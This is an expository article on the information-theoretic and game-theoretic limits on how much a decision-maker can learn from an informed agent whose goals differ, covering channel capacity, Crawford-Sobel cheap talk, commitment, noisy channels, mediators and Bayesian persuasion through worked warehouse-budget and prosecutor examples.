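# How much a principal can learn from an agent with different goals: the information-theoretic limits

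## Two limits on learning: what the channel can carry and what the agent will say

In economics and game theory, a principal is a party that has to make a decision, and an agent is a party that knows something the decision depends on. Examples include a company board and its project adviser, a judge and a prosecutor, and the controller of a power grid and the equipment that sends it readings. Often the two want different decisions, and the principal then has to work out how much it can learn from an agent that chooses what to report with other goals in mind.

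Information theory, which began with Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), gives the maximum amount of information a channel can carry. The game theory of communication, which began with Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), studies how much an informed party will reveal when lying carries no penalty. Le Treust and Tomala's *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2019) describes both limits. The sender may not want the receiver to know the truth, and the channel may be too narrow or too noisy to convey it.

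A board must set the budget for a new warehouse. Its adviser has studied the site and knows the right figure, which is 4, 8, 12 or 16 million dollars. The board considers the four figures equally likely. The adviser always wants 3 million more than the right figure, because a generous budget makes the adviser's job easier. The board is the principal and the adviser is the agent. The right figure is the state, which only the agent knows. The report is what the adviser tells the board, and the action is the budget the board then sets. The 3 million is the agent's bias, b.

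Both parties dislike large misses far more than small ones. If θ is the state and a the action, the principal's payoff is −(a − θ)² and the agent's is −(a − θ − b)². Wolitzky (2024) uses these payoffs and the same four-state example, in smaller units, in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. With no report, the board does best by choosing the average, 10 million, and its average squared miss is 20.

### What the channel can carry

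Shannon measured information by the uncertainty it removes. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Four equally likely budgets take two such questions, so the board starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. For unequal probabilities Shannon averaged log₂(1/p) over the possible outcomes and called the result entropy:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

His example is a source that emits four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits of four equally likely letters, because the source is a little predictable. An engineer can exploit this with a code that uses one binary digit for the most common letter, two for the next and three for each of the rare ones, which averages 1.75 digits per letter.

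Mutual information is the entropy of a quantity before one sees a signal, minus the average entropy that remains afterwards. Shannon illustrated it with a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones in equal number, and gets 1 in 100 of them wrong. The receiver does not know which digits are wrong, so 0.081 bits of uncertainty remain per digit, and the line delivers 1,000 − 81 = 919 bits a second. Counting only the correct digits would give 990, but it would also give 500 bits a second for a line whose output had nothing to do with its input, since half the digits would match by chance.

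How much information gets through also depends on the input, since a line that carries only zeros removes no uncertainty even if it is free of noise. Channel capacity is the mutual information between input and output under the best choice of inputs. For Shannon's noisy line, the best choice is an even mix of zeros and ones, which gives a capacity of those 919 bits a second. Shannon proved that suitable coding can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below capacity, and that at higher rates the receiver is left with uncertainty at least as large as the excess. The capacity of a noiseless channel is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible messages, so a form with eight boxes, of which the adviser must tick one, has a capacity of 3 bits.

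Two inequalities turn bits into a limit on what a principal can know, and Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, set out both. The data-processing inequality covers whatever the principal does once the report has arrived. If the principal's estimate depends on the state only through the report, then

I(state; estimate) ≤ I(state; report)

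where I stands for mutual information. Clever analysts may lose some of what a report contains, but they cannot add to it unless they have another source of facts. Fano's inequality converts bits into errors. When the state is one of M equally likely possibilities and the estimate carries I bits about it,

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

Suppose the board must identify the right one of 1,024 equally likely site plans from a report that carries 3 bits. The base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is 10, so the board errs with probability at least 1 − (3 + 1)/10 = 0.6.

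By Fano's inequality, the board guesses wrong at least 60% of the time under any scheme that conveys 3 bits on average, and actual reports do worse. With the eight-box form, the adviser can narrow 1,024 plans down to 128, and the board then guesses wrong 99.2% of the time. An adviser who names the exact plan on a random 30% of occasions and otherwise stays silent also conveys 3 bits on average, but the board is then wrong about 70% of the time.

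This derivation does not depend on the agent's goals. The same floor applies to an adviser who shares all of the board's goals but can send only 3 bits. The board can get below it only with a channel that carries more bits or an easier question.

### What the agent has reason to say

The budget question, by comparison, has only 2 bits of entropy. Any conversation can carry that much, and a loyal adviser would answer the question in a sentence. A biased adviser is harder to learn from because they choose the code that suits their own interests, a problem outside Shannon's theory. As Le Treust and Tomala point out, information theory deals with a sender and receiver whose interests coincide perfectly, and who agree on a code because both want the message to arrive.

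Strategic lying differs from noise. Vora and Kulkarni (2020), in *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, distinguish a defunct sender, whose output may have no connection with the truth, from a strategic one, who lies about some states and is honest about others depending on what there is to gain. They recall the boy who cried wolf, who wants the villagers to believe there is a wolf whether or not there is one. If he expects them to listen, he cries every time, so his cry carries zero bits even when they hear it perfectly. But his lies depend on what he wants, so a principal who knows what the agent wants can predict which reports to distrust.

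The adviser's report depends on how it expects the board to react, and the board's reaction depends on how it thinks the adviser chooses what to report. Game theorists resolve this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, which is a reporting rule for the agent and a reaction rule for the principal such that neither gains by changing its own rule alone. In games of this kind, they also require that the principal's beliefs after each report follow from the agent's rule by ordinary probability.

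Full honesty fails this test. Suppose the adviser always tells the truth and the board always believes it. When the right figure is 4 million, the adviser wants 7 million. Telling the truth produces a budget 3 million too low for the adviser, while reporting 8 million produces one only 1 million too high, so the adviser lies. At the other extreme, the adviser's words have no connection with the state, and the board ignores them and sets 10 million. Neither can do better by changing only their own behavior, so this is an equilibrium. Game theorists call it babbling, and it exists whenever sending a message does not in itself make either side better or worse off.

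The adviser can still reveal part of what it knows. Suppose the adviser says "low" when the right figure is 4 million and "not low" otherwise. The board sets 4 million on hearing "low" and 12 million, the average of 8, 12 and 16, on hearing "not low". When the figure is 4, the adviser wants 7, which is closer to 4 than to 12, so it says "low". At every higher figure, the amount the adviser wants is closer to 12 than to 4, so it says "not low". The board's average squared miss drops from 20 to 8, the lowest possible in any equilibrium. Sobel and Crawford proved that, under standard assumptions, the adviser's report reveals only a range in every equilibrium.

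Since a game can have several equilibria, "how much can the principal learn?" usually means how much it can learn in the best one. This convention is fairly harmless with squared-error payoffs, because both parties prefer the equilibrium with the smaller average squared error for the principal, as Wolitzky shows. With other payoffs, they can disagree. The forum post *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* gives a game in which the principal earns 10 for matching its action to one of two states, nothing for a mismatch, and 8 for a safe action in either state. The agent much prefers the safe action. If the agent sends the same message in both states, guessing earns the principal only 5 on average, so the principal plays safe. The agent prefers this equilibrium, while the principal prefers another in which the agent reveals the state.

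### Who can commit

All of this assumes that both parties are free to change their minds. Commitment means that one of them visibly gives up that freedom in advance. This changes the outcome a great deal in the warehouse case.

Suppose the adviser commits, before visiting the site, to a reporting policy that the board can see and rely on. The board will then answer each report with the average of the figures consistent with it, so the budget averages 10 million over the four cases under any policy. The adviser can influence only how closely the budget tracks the right figure, and poor tracking hurts both sides. The adviser's best policy is therefore full disclosure. The adviser's bias is as large as before, but the commitment prevents the adviser from acting on it after seeing the figure.

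That result depends on the payoffs. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty does best by committing to an investigation that reveals only part of the truth.

Suppose instead that the board commits to adding 1.1 million to whatever figure the adviser reports. When the right figure is 4, the truth yields a budget of 5.1, which is 1.9 short of the adviser's wish, and a report of "8" yields 9.1, which overshoots it by 2.1. The adviser therefore slightly prefers to tell the truth. The same arithmetic holds at 8 and at 12, and at 16 there is no higher figure to report. The board learns the right figure every time but overspends by 1.1 million, a squared miss of 1.21. This works only if the board can't back out of its commitment. After hearing "4" it would rather set 4, and an adviser who expects it to do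 so will lie again.

| Who commits | Usual name | Whose behaviour must still be a best response | Board's average squared miss (20 with no report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Cheap talk | Both parties' | 8 in the best equilibrium |
| The agent, to a reporting policy | Bayesian persuasion | The principal's | 0 |
| The principal, to a rule for reading reports | Mechanism design | The agent's | 1.21 with the "plus 1.1" rule |

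Le Treust and Tomala (2020), in *Point-to-Point Strategic Communication*, solved a single problem for all three cases and for a pair that cooperates. They put a noisy channel between the parties and gave each party its own measure of error. In all four solutions, the information about the state that gets across cannot exceed the channel's capacity. The solutions differ in whose self-interest adds a further constraint, which depends on who can commit. Vora and Kulkarni found that when the principal commits and wants to recover states without error, the rate of learning is the smaller of the channel's error-free capacity and the information extraction capacity, a number that depends only on the agent's preferences.

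### Three meanings of "learn"

Theorems in this field use different measures of how much the principal learns. Some use the mutual information between the state and the report, in bits. Vora and Kulkarni count the states that the principal recovers exactly. Much of the economics literature measures how much the report raises the principal's expected payoff from the decision.

These measures can give different rankings, even in the warehouse example. Suppose nobody commits, and the adviser sends one message when the figure is 4 or 16 and another when it is 8 or 12. The board learns exactly 1 bit, but the average is 10 million after either message, so it always sets a budget of 10 million. This is also an equilibrium, because the adviser cannot shift the budget and has no reason to do anything else. The bit identifies no state exactly and improves no decision. The "low" or "not low" equilibrium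 conveys only 0.81 bits, but it identifies one of the four states exactly and cuts the squared miss from 20 to 8. Under the "plus 1.1" rule, the board recovers every state but still overspends every time.

Computer security has a starker example, with an eavesdropper in the principal's place. Gaboardi and Stoughton, in *Quantitative Information Flow*, compare two programs that handle a secret number. For a 64-bit secret, the first program prints the whole number when it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine bits. Measured by mutual information, they leak roughly the same amount, 8 bits and 9 bits. But an eavesdropper on the first program learns the whole secret one time in eight, while an eavesdropper on the second always has 55 bits left to guess.

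Gaboardi and Stoughton use a gain function to measure how much a report helps with a decision. The function is a table that scores each possible action in each possible state, and a report's value is how much it raises the best expected score. A table that gives 1 for naming the state and 0 for anything else measures exact recovery. If the score is instead the negative of the board's squared error, the "low" or "not low" report has a value of 12 and the one-bit report has a value of zero.

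## Unverified reports: how a conflict of interest limits the bits

The warehouse example allowed only four possible budgets. Suppose instead that the right budget can be anywhere between 0 and 20 million dollars, with every value equally likely, and that the adviser still wants 3 million more than the right budget. Neither side commits to anything, and the board cannot check the report. This is the cheap-talk setting that Crawford and Sobel analyzed. Dividing every amount by 20 million simplifies the formulas. The right budget becomes a state θ between 0 and 1, and the adviser's bias b becomes 0.15. The payoffs are still squared losses.

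### Why only a range gets through

With four budgets, honesty failed because a bias of 3 million was large compared with the 4 million gaps between the figures. An adviser who wanted only 1.5 million extra would tell the truth, since the true figure would be 1.5 million less than the adviser wanted and the next figure up would be 2.5 million more. Wolitzky points out that this honesty depends on the gaps and fails when the possible figures are close enough together. When the state can take any value, the agent can always shift its report slightly, and any positive bias makes that worth doing.

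The principal cannot fix this by discounting the report. If the agent inflated it by a known amount, the principal could subtract that amount and recover the state. But once the principal subtracts b, the agent gains by adding 2b, and each larger discount leads the agent to inflate further, so no fixed amount of inflation is stable.

Some information survives, but any two actions that the principal might choose in equilibrium after hearing different reports must be at least 2b apart. At some border state θ*, the agent is indifferent between the two actions. It prefers the lower action below the border and the higher one above it. The agent's ideal action at the border is θ* + b, so its indifference means that θ* + b lies exactly halfway between the two actions. The lower action is the principal's average over states that all lie below the border, so it is at most θ*, which is b below the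 halfway point. The higher action is as far above the halfway point as the lower one is below it, so the gap between them is at least 2b.

All the actions lie between 0 and 1, so only a finite number of them fit. The states that lead to any one action form an interval, because the agent's preference between two actions switches only once as the state rises. So the agent in effect tells the principal which of several intervals contains the state, and the principal chooses the action at the middle of that interval.

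### Counting the intervals

The border condition also fixes how long the intervals are. Call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1. The principal's actions on either side of the boundary t_j are the midpoints of the two neighboring intervals, and the agent's ideal action at t_j must lie halfway between them:

t_j + b = (t_{j−1} + 2t_j + t_{j+1}) / 4

Rearranged, this becomes

(t_{j+1} − t_j) = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b

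Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. At a boundary, the agent wants to push the action upward, and only the risk of overshooting its preferred action deters it. The upper interval must be long enough that its midpoint overshoots that preferred action by as much as the lower interval's midpoint falls short of it.

If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. The first interval needs a positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use the same recursion to score language models as advisers, and give the largest possible N as

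N(b) = ⌈−1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the board and its adviser, with b = 0.15, the answer is two. The first interval has length 0.2 and the second 0.8, so the adviser can say credibly only whether the right figure is above or below 4 million. The board then sets 2 million or 12 million. An adviser who has found that the figure is exactly 4 million wants 7 million, which is halfway between.

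Within an interval of length ℓ, the principal's average squared error is ℓ²/12. Averaging over all the intervals gives

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the error that would remain if a loyal agent could name one of N equal intervals. The second is the error added by having to make the intervals unequal. At b = 0.04, the two terms are 0.0052 and 0.0080, so the unequal lengths of the intervals cause more error than their small number.

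| Bias b | Most intervals N | Shortest and longest interval | Bits | Principal's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 and 0.263 | 2.55 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 and 0.490 | 1.53 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013 and 0.653 | 1.01 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 and 0.740 | 0.83 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0833 |

The bits column gives the entropy of which interval the agent reports. At b = 0.25, a single interval covers the whole range, so the principal's error of 0.0833 is the same as it would be with no report.

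### Bits against bias

Shannon's limit doesn't restrict any row of this table, because the form with eight boxes from the previous section has a capacity of 3 bits, which is enough for every row. Even if an adviser with a bias of 0.01 wrote a thousand pages, the board's decision would depend only on which of seven intervals the adviser indicated.

For small biases, N is close to √(1/(2b)). If the intervals were equal, the report would carry log₂ N bits. Their unequal lengths cost about 0.28 bits, which leaves roughly

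½ log₂(1/(2b)) − 0.28

One more bit therefore requires a bias about four times smaller. In the table, cutting b from 0.04 to 0.01 raises the information from 1.53 to 2.55 bits. A loyal agent can convey one more bit by sending one more binary digit, but for a biased agent the required bias soon becomes unrealistically small. For an adviser to convey 10 bits about a budget between 0 and 20 million dollars, the adviser's bias would have to be about $6.50.

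*Agents That Model Agents* (2026), a paper by Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues on mobile networks run by language-model agents, uses this result to define a capacity. It bounds the credible information between two agents by log₂ N(Δ), where Δ measures how far apart their goals are and N is the formula above. At Δ = 1/4 the capacity is zero. This usefully puts the two limits on one scale, but the bound can be loose. At Δ = 0.04 it gives 2 bits, while the best equilibrium delivers 1.53. The formula also assumes a uniform state, squared losses and a single report over a perfect channel. Chergui and colleagues call it a fundamental limit, which is too strong, because changing the channel changes the limit.

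The theorem limits the information about the state that reaches the principal's action, but the report itself can carry more. Suppose the agent reports how far the state lies from 1/2 but never on which side. Whatever the distance, the two candidate states average 1/2, so the principal always chooses 1/2. The agent cannot move the action and has no reason to lie, so this is an equilibrium at any bias. The report narrows a continuum of states down to two points, which no finite number of bits could do. It is an extreme version of the warehouse report that separated "4 or 16" from "8 or 12". *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) states the result in terms of actions: every equilibrium produces the same joint pattern of states and actions as some equilibrium with intervals.

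### Which equilibrium to expect

The table lists the best case. Wolitzky notes that if an equilibrium with N intervals is possible, so is one with any smaller number, down to the babbling equilibrium, which has only one interval. (Sobel and Crawford's original proof of this contained an error, which Kandori and Kono corrected in 2019.) At b = 0.01, the principal could therefore learn any of seven different amounts, ranging from 0 to 2.55 bits.

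Sobel and Crawford argued informally that the parties would settle on the most informative equilibrium. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), as summarized by Wolitzky, gave that view some formal support. They asked whether an agent in the lowest state would want to prove that the state is lowest, if it could. An agent known to favor high actions should have little trouble persuading the principal that the state is low, so an equilibrium in which it would want to reveal the lowest state looks unstable.

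When b = 0.04, the lowest interval in the three-interval equilibrium runs from 0 to 0.173, and the principal responds to it with 0.087. An agent in state 0 wants 0.04, so this response is 0.047 too high. If the agent could prove that the state is 0, the principal would choose 0, which is only 0.04 too low, so the agent would prove it. In the four-interval equilibrium, the lowest interval runs from 0 to 0.01 and the principal chooses 0.005. This is closer to 0.04 than 0 is, so the agent would not gain by proving the state. In the uniform case with squared losses, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes the test.

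The test assumes a power to confess that the agent does not have, so it needs a further justification. Wolitzky describes one. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the agent is simply honest and the principal simply credulous, or that lying has a tiny cost, and suppose too that higher states always lead to higher reports and higher reports to higher actions. Every equilibrium that meets these conditions passes the test. Whether either assumption would be enough without the other is unclear. The cautious reading is that the table gives an upper bound for rational parties, and that nothing in the basic theory stops them from doing worse. (Experiments, which a later section covers, often find agents revealing more than the bound.)

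Outside this model, even finding the upper bound can be hard. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies games with any finite number of states and actions and arbitrary payoffs. It proves that deciding whether the principal can do better than it would by ignoring the agent is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. A simple formula like N(b) is therefore unlikely to exist for conflicts in general.

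Repeated dealings can make an adviser more honest. Suppose an adviser and a board face a new, unrelated decision every month, and the truth comes out at the end of each one. The board can threaten to ignore the adviser for good after the first lie. If the adviser cares enough about the future, this threat can keep the adviser fully honest, and the board gets its best possible payoff. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that the threat is credible, because ignoring the adviser after a lie hurts both sides, and both would rather agree to start afresh. They therefore require that the two sides never reach a point where both would prefer to switch to another phase of the same arrangement. They prove that the board's payoff then always falls short of its best by at least a fixed amount. The board can still get the truth if, in return, it chooses an action somewhat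 closer to the adviser's wishes than the facts alone would justify. All of this depends on the truth coming out afterward and on the adviser expecting to advise the board again.

### Conflicts of other shapes

A constant bias is a special kind of disagreement in which both parties want the action to rise one for one with the state, and their preferred actions differ only by a fixed amount. Other conflicts of interest allow anything from full disclosure to no disclosure.

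Dilmé lets the bias vary with the state and analyzes the case where it is small everywhere. Intervals still lengthen in the direction the agent wants to push. If the states are uniform and the bias at state θ is βb(θ), with β small, the squared length of the interval around θ is roughly β times a function c(θ) whose slope is 8b(θ). For a constant bias β, the length is about √(8βθ), consistent with the table.

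Reducing a conflict of interest can therefore make communication worse. In Dilmé's example, a central banker who knows the state of the economy talks to the private sector. A successor who is just as tough on high inflation but more lenient on low inflation may communicate less precisely and leave everyone worse off. Suppose the bias is β(1 − 2θ), so that the agent wants the action nudged toward the middle, upward in low states and downward in high ones. Intervals are then tiny at both ends and longest in the middle. If the bias is halved in the lower half of the range only, the middle intervals stay as long as before, because they must still shrink all the way up to θ = 1 and the upper half has not changed. Going down from the middle, however, the intervals now shrink only half as fast, so the lowest ones remain long. By Dilmé's formula, the principal's expected squared error rises by an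 eighth, even though the agent's goals are closer to the principal's in half of all states and no further away in the rest.

An agent with a conflict of interest can sometimes reveal more when it has more than one dimension to report on. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either sale. A claim that both products are excellent carries no information, since the seller would make it regardless. But the seller can credibly say which product suits the buyer better, because it gains nothing by lying about that. If the buyer's values for each product and for buying nothing are all uniform between 0 and 1, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. Wolitzky doubts whether such equilibria are robust, because they depend on the seller's indifference.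 Even a small private preference, such as one created by a slightly higher margin on one product, could decide what the seller says.

Deimen and Szalay (2014), in *Smooth, strategic communication*, find a case in which the report is a precise number even though the parties disagree. A politician must decide how far to raise taxes and asks an expert to look into the cost of government debt and the effect on employment. Both care about both issues but weigh them differently. Suppose the expert's ideal tax rise is 2d + e and the politician's is d + 2e, where d and e are independent pieces of news about debt and employment, each following a bell curve around zero. If he reported d and e separately, she would apply her own weights, so he would have reason to distort them. But if he reports only his conclusion, 2d + e, and e has twice the variance of d, her best estimate of her own ideal is exactly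 the number he reports. She therefore adopts his recommendation, and he has no reason to misreport it. If the variance of d is 1, the report reduces her expected squared error from 9 to 3.

She can therefore learn the expert's conclusion in full, but not the reasons behind it. This requires the right balance between the two kinds of news. With any other balance, messages in Deimen and Szalay's model again reveal only intervals. They argue that the balance is less of a coincidence than it looks, because it arises when a politician chooses her adviser well, knowing that the adviser will then decide what to investigate.

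Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025) show in *When Can Communication Be Informative?* that when the principal has only two options, such as approving or rejecting a project, a report can influence the choice only if both parties want approval in at least one state and both want rejection in at least one other. If they agree in every state, an equilibrium exists in which both always get what they want. If they agree in only some states, the report's influence also depends on how much the principal gains or loses in each. Suppose there are three equally likely states. Both parties want approval in the first and rejection in the second, but in the third only the agent wants approval. An agent that recommends approval in the first and third states can still be worth following, provided the principal gains more from approving in the first than it loses by approving in the third. If the loss is larger,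 the principal rejects even when the agent recommends approval, so the advice has no effect.

With three or more options, the agent's report can change what the principal does even when their preferences are perfectly misaligned. Kamada and Siththaranjan construct games where this happens, using a definition of misalignment that would rule out any influence if there were only two options. When there are also more than two states, the principal can benefit from the report.

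In *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, Lyu and Suen (2022) compare how the value of each action changes from one state to another, which is a better guide to such cases than whether the parties rank the actions alike. With two states, if the actions whose value rises most for the principal are those whose value rises least for the agent, the agent conveys no information, even when both parties rank all the actions identically in one of the states.

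*Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (Munif, Varma and Lasaulce, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent that wants the principal's estimate to equal k times the state, as when a sensor's owner wants a controller to underreact to every reading. The agent reveals everything if k is above 1/2 and nothing if k is below 1/2. Adding a fixed bias to the agent's target doesn't change this. But the agent commits to its reporting policy in advance, so the result belongs to Bayesian persuasion, and an agent that chose its report after seeing the state would reveal less. The sharp threshold also depends on squared losses.

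### How noise can help

So far the channel has been perfect, and in Shannon's theory a noisier channel never helps. With a biased agent it can. Roger Myerson gave the first known example in 1991. The principal chooses X, Y or Z, and two states are equally likely. The blog post *example where imperfect message* (2007) lists the payoffs:

| State | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | agent 2, principal 3 | agent 0, principal 2 | agent −1, principal 0 |
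| B | agent 1, principal 0 | agent 2, principal 2 | agent 0, principal 3 |

The agent can send a carrier pigeon. Suppose first that pigeons always arrive and that the agent sends one only in state A. If no pigeon comes, the principal knows that the state is B and picks Z, which gives the agent 0. The agent would get 1 by sending a pigeon in state B too, so it does, and the signal then carries no information about the state. The principal then picks Y, which gives it 2 in either state.

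Now suppose hunters shoot down half the pigeons. If no pigeon arrives, the principal can no longer be sure that the state is B, since the pigeon may have been shot. It puts the chance of A at one third and picks Y. In state B, the agent gets 2 by staying silent and only 1.5 on average by sending a pigeon, so it stays silent. In state A it sends one, and half the time the principal receives it and picks X. The principal's average payoff rises from 2 to 2.25 and the agent's from 1 to 1.5. The agent could not have created this ambiguity by sending pigeons only half the time, because in state A it always wants the message to arrive.

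*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds noise to the model with a uniform state. With a small probability ε, the channel replaces the agent's message with a random one, and the principal cannot tell when this has happened. At b = 0.1, a perfect channel supports two intervals, divided at 0.3, with an error of 0.0308. With ε = 1/126, there is an equilibrium with three intervals, divided at 0.04 and 0.32, and the error falls to 0.0300.

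This works because of the agent's code. The agent uses one specific message for each of the top two intervals, and for the lowest interval it picks at random from all the other messages. A random error almost never produces one of the two specific messages, so errors nearly always look like reports of a low state. When the principal receives such a report, it allows for the chance of an error and chooses 0.10, although the average state in the lowest interval is only 0.02. This higher choice suits an agent with an upward bias, which is now willing to report a low state because it loses less by doing so.

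Blume and colleagues split the change into three parts. The finer intervals alone would reduce the error from 0.0308 to 0.0280. Losing some messages to noise raises it to 0.0285, and the principal's inability to tell which messages are errors raises it to 0.0300. The net gain is small, but in this model a little noise helps at almost every bias below 1/2. Between 1/4 and 1/2, where a single report over a perfect channel cannot influence the principal, noise makes useful communication possible.

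### A neutral intermediary

A third party can add noise deliberately. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) considers a neutral mediator who hears the agent's report in private and then recommends an action under a rule that both sides know. The principal can ignore the recommendation. A mediator who only passed on reports, or omitted parts of them, would be useless, since the agent could do that without help. At almost every bias below 1/2, the best mediator has to randomize.

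How much such a mediator can achieve follows from two requirements. The agent must be willing to tell the mediator the truth, which ties its payoff in every state to its payoff in the lowest one. The principal must be willing to follow the advice, so each recommended action has to equal the average state behind it. Together, the two requirements fix the principal's expected squared error at

(b(1 − b) + L) / 3

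where L is the agent's own expected squared loss when the state is 0. Nothing else about the rule matters. The formula also covers direct and noisy talk. Since L cannot be negative, no form of talk can bring the error below b(1 − b)/3, and a rule reaches that floor exactly when an agent in the lowest state gets its ideal action, b.

When b = 0.3, an agent in state 0 wants 0.3. With no useful report, the principal chooses 0.5, so L is (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04 and the error is (0.21 + 0.04)/3 = 0.0833. The floor on the error is 0.21/3 = 0.07.

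The best rule for this bias uses two recommendations, 0.3 and 0.567. If the agent reports a state below 2/15, the mediator recommends 0.3. If it reports a higher state, the mediator recommends 0.567, except that with probability 7/52, or about 13%, it recommends 0.3. The principal hears the lower recommendation a quarter of the time. The states that lead to it, some below 2/15 and some above, average exactly 0.3, so the principal is willing to follow it. The agent reports honestly because at 2/15 it wants 0.433, halfway between the two actions, so it prefers the lower action below that state and the higher action above it. The recommendation carries about 0.32 bits about the state.

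Without the mixing, the scheme fails. A report of "low", meaning a state below 2/15, would lead the principal to choose 0.067. That is far too low for an agent with this bias, so every agent with a state above 1/60 would claim to be in the higher group. The principal would then take "low" to mean below 1/60 and choose an even smaller action, after which no agent would say "low".

How much the mediator helps depends on the bias b. At b = 0.08, the floor is 0.0245 and direct talk gives 0.0263. At b = 0.25, the figures are 0.0625 and 0.0833. At b = 0.01 and b = 0.12, the two figures agree to four decimal places. Direct talk reaches the floor exactly when b equals 1/(2N²) for a whole number N, such as at 1/8 or 1/18. These are the only biases below 1/2 at which a little noise does not help.

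The parties can sometimes do without the mediator if they talk for longer. In a scheme by Krishna and Morgan, the agent first says whether the state is above or below some threshold, while both sides announce random numbers that together act as a lottery neither can rig. If the state is high, the lottery decides whether the agent goes on to give more detail. This uncertainty makes the agent willing to reveal more in the first round. Goltsman and colleagues prove that two rounds of this kind match the best mediator when the bias is at most 1/8, and that no fixed number of rounds does for biases between 1/8 and 1/2. Talk over several rounds can still convey something at biases up to 1/√8, or about 0.35, which includes b = 0.3, where a single direct report is useless.

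The mediator has an advantage only if the agent believes that its report will stay private, and both sides believe that the mediator will randomize even when it knows that the lower recommendation is wrong. A neutral party whose ruling binds the principal does better still, but that is a form of delegation. Once the bias reaches 1/2, none of these arrangements helps, and the principal does best to choose 0.5 whatever the agent says.

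## When the agent commits to a reporting policy

So far the agent has chosen its report after seeing the state, so the principal had to assume the agent would report whatever served it best. In Bayesian persuasion, the agent instead commits to a reporting policy before seeing the state. It can then no longer decide case by case whether to lie, which gives the principal a reason to listen to its reports.

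In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor and a judge both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge dislikes wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, what to ask the experts), and the law requires him to report the full result.

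If the prosecutor could say anything he liked, his statements would carry no information and the judge would always acquit. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. He does best with one that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. It produces an incriminating result in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she reasons correctly and knows that 70% are innocent.

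### Spreading the principal's beliefs

The principal's belief before a report is its prior, and its belief afterwards is its posterior. The prosecutor's investigation moves the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.5 with probability 0.6, and to 0 with probability 0.4. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.3, the same as the prior. This always holds for anyone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, because if they expected every possible report to raise their belief, they would already hold a higher one.

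Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior, there is a policy that produces it. The probability that this policy sends a report in a given state is the report's overall probability times the posterior it should give that state, divided by the state's prior probability. For example, an innocent defendant gets the incriminating result with probability 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 3/7.

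The agent can therefore ignore the details of tests and witnesses and look for the best spread of beliefs. For the prosecutor, the graph of the agent's payoff against the principal's belief is 0 at every belief below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. In general, an agent can reach any point on the straight line between two points on its graph by mixing the corresponding posteriors. Its best payoff at each prior is the height of the concave closure, the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph. The prosecutor's closure rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5 and then stays flat, so the prosecutor's best payoff at a prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

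The agent does best to say nothing if the graph bulges upward everywhere (a concave payoff) and to disclose everything if it sags everywhere (a convex payoff). This is why the committed adviser in the warehouse example told the board the exact figure. The board always sets the budget at its average estimate, so the adviser's expected loss is the variance of the figure under the board's beliefs plus the square of the bias. Variance is concave in beliefs, so the adviser's payoff, which is the negative of this loss, is convex, and full disclosure is best however large the bias.

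The prosecutor's optimal policy has two features that Kamenica and Gentzkow show to be general. When the principal takes the action that the agent likes least, it is certain that the action is right, so the judge never acquits a guilty defendant. When the principal remains uncertain, it is indifferent between two actions, because if it were more certain than it needed to be to take the agent's preferred action, the agent could have induced that action more often. Because of the second feature, the judge is right 70% of the time with the prosecutor's investigation, the same as if she acquitted everyone without it.

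A principal can also learn less from an agent whose interests are closer to their own, a result that Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast with earlier work on strategic communication. The prosecutor's investigation gives the judge 0.28 bits on average. A judge who required 90% certainty to convict would have interests further from the prosecutor's but would get 0.72 bits, because he would need a more accurate investigation to convince her. A judge who required only 40% would get 0.15 bits.

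### Persuasion through a narrow channel

The prosecutor needed only two possible results, and the judge received them without error. Le Treust and Tomala studied what happens when a committed agent has many things to report but only a limited channel.

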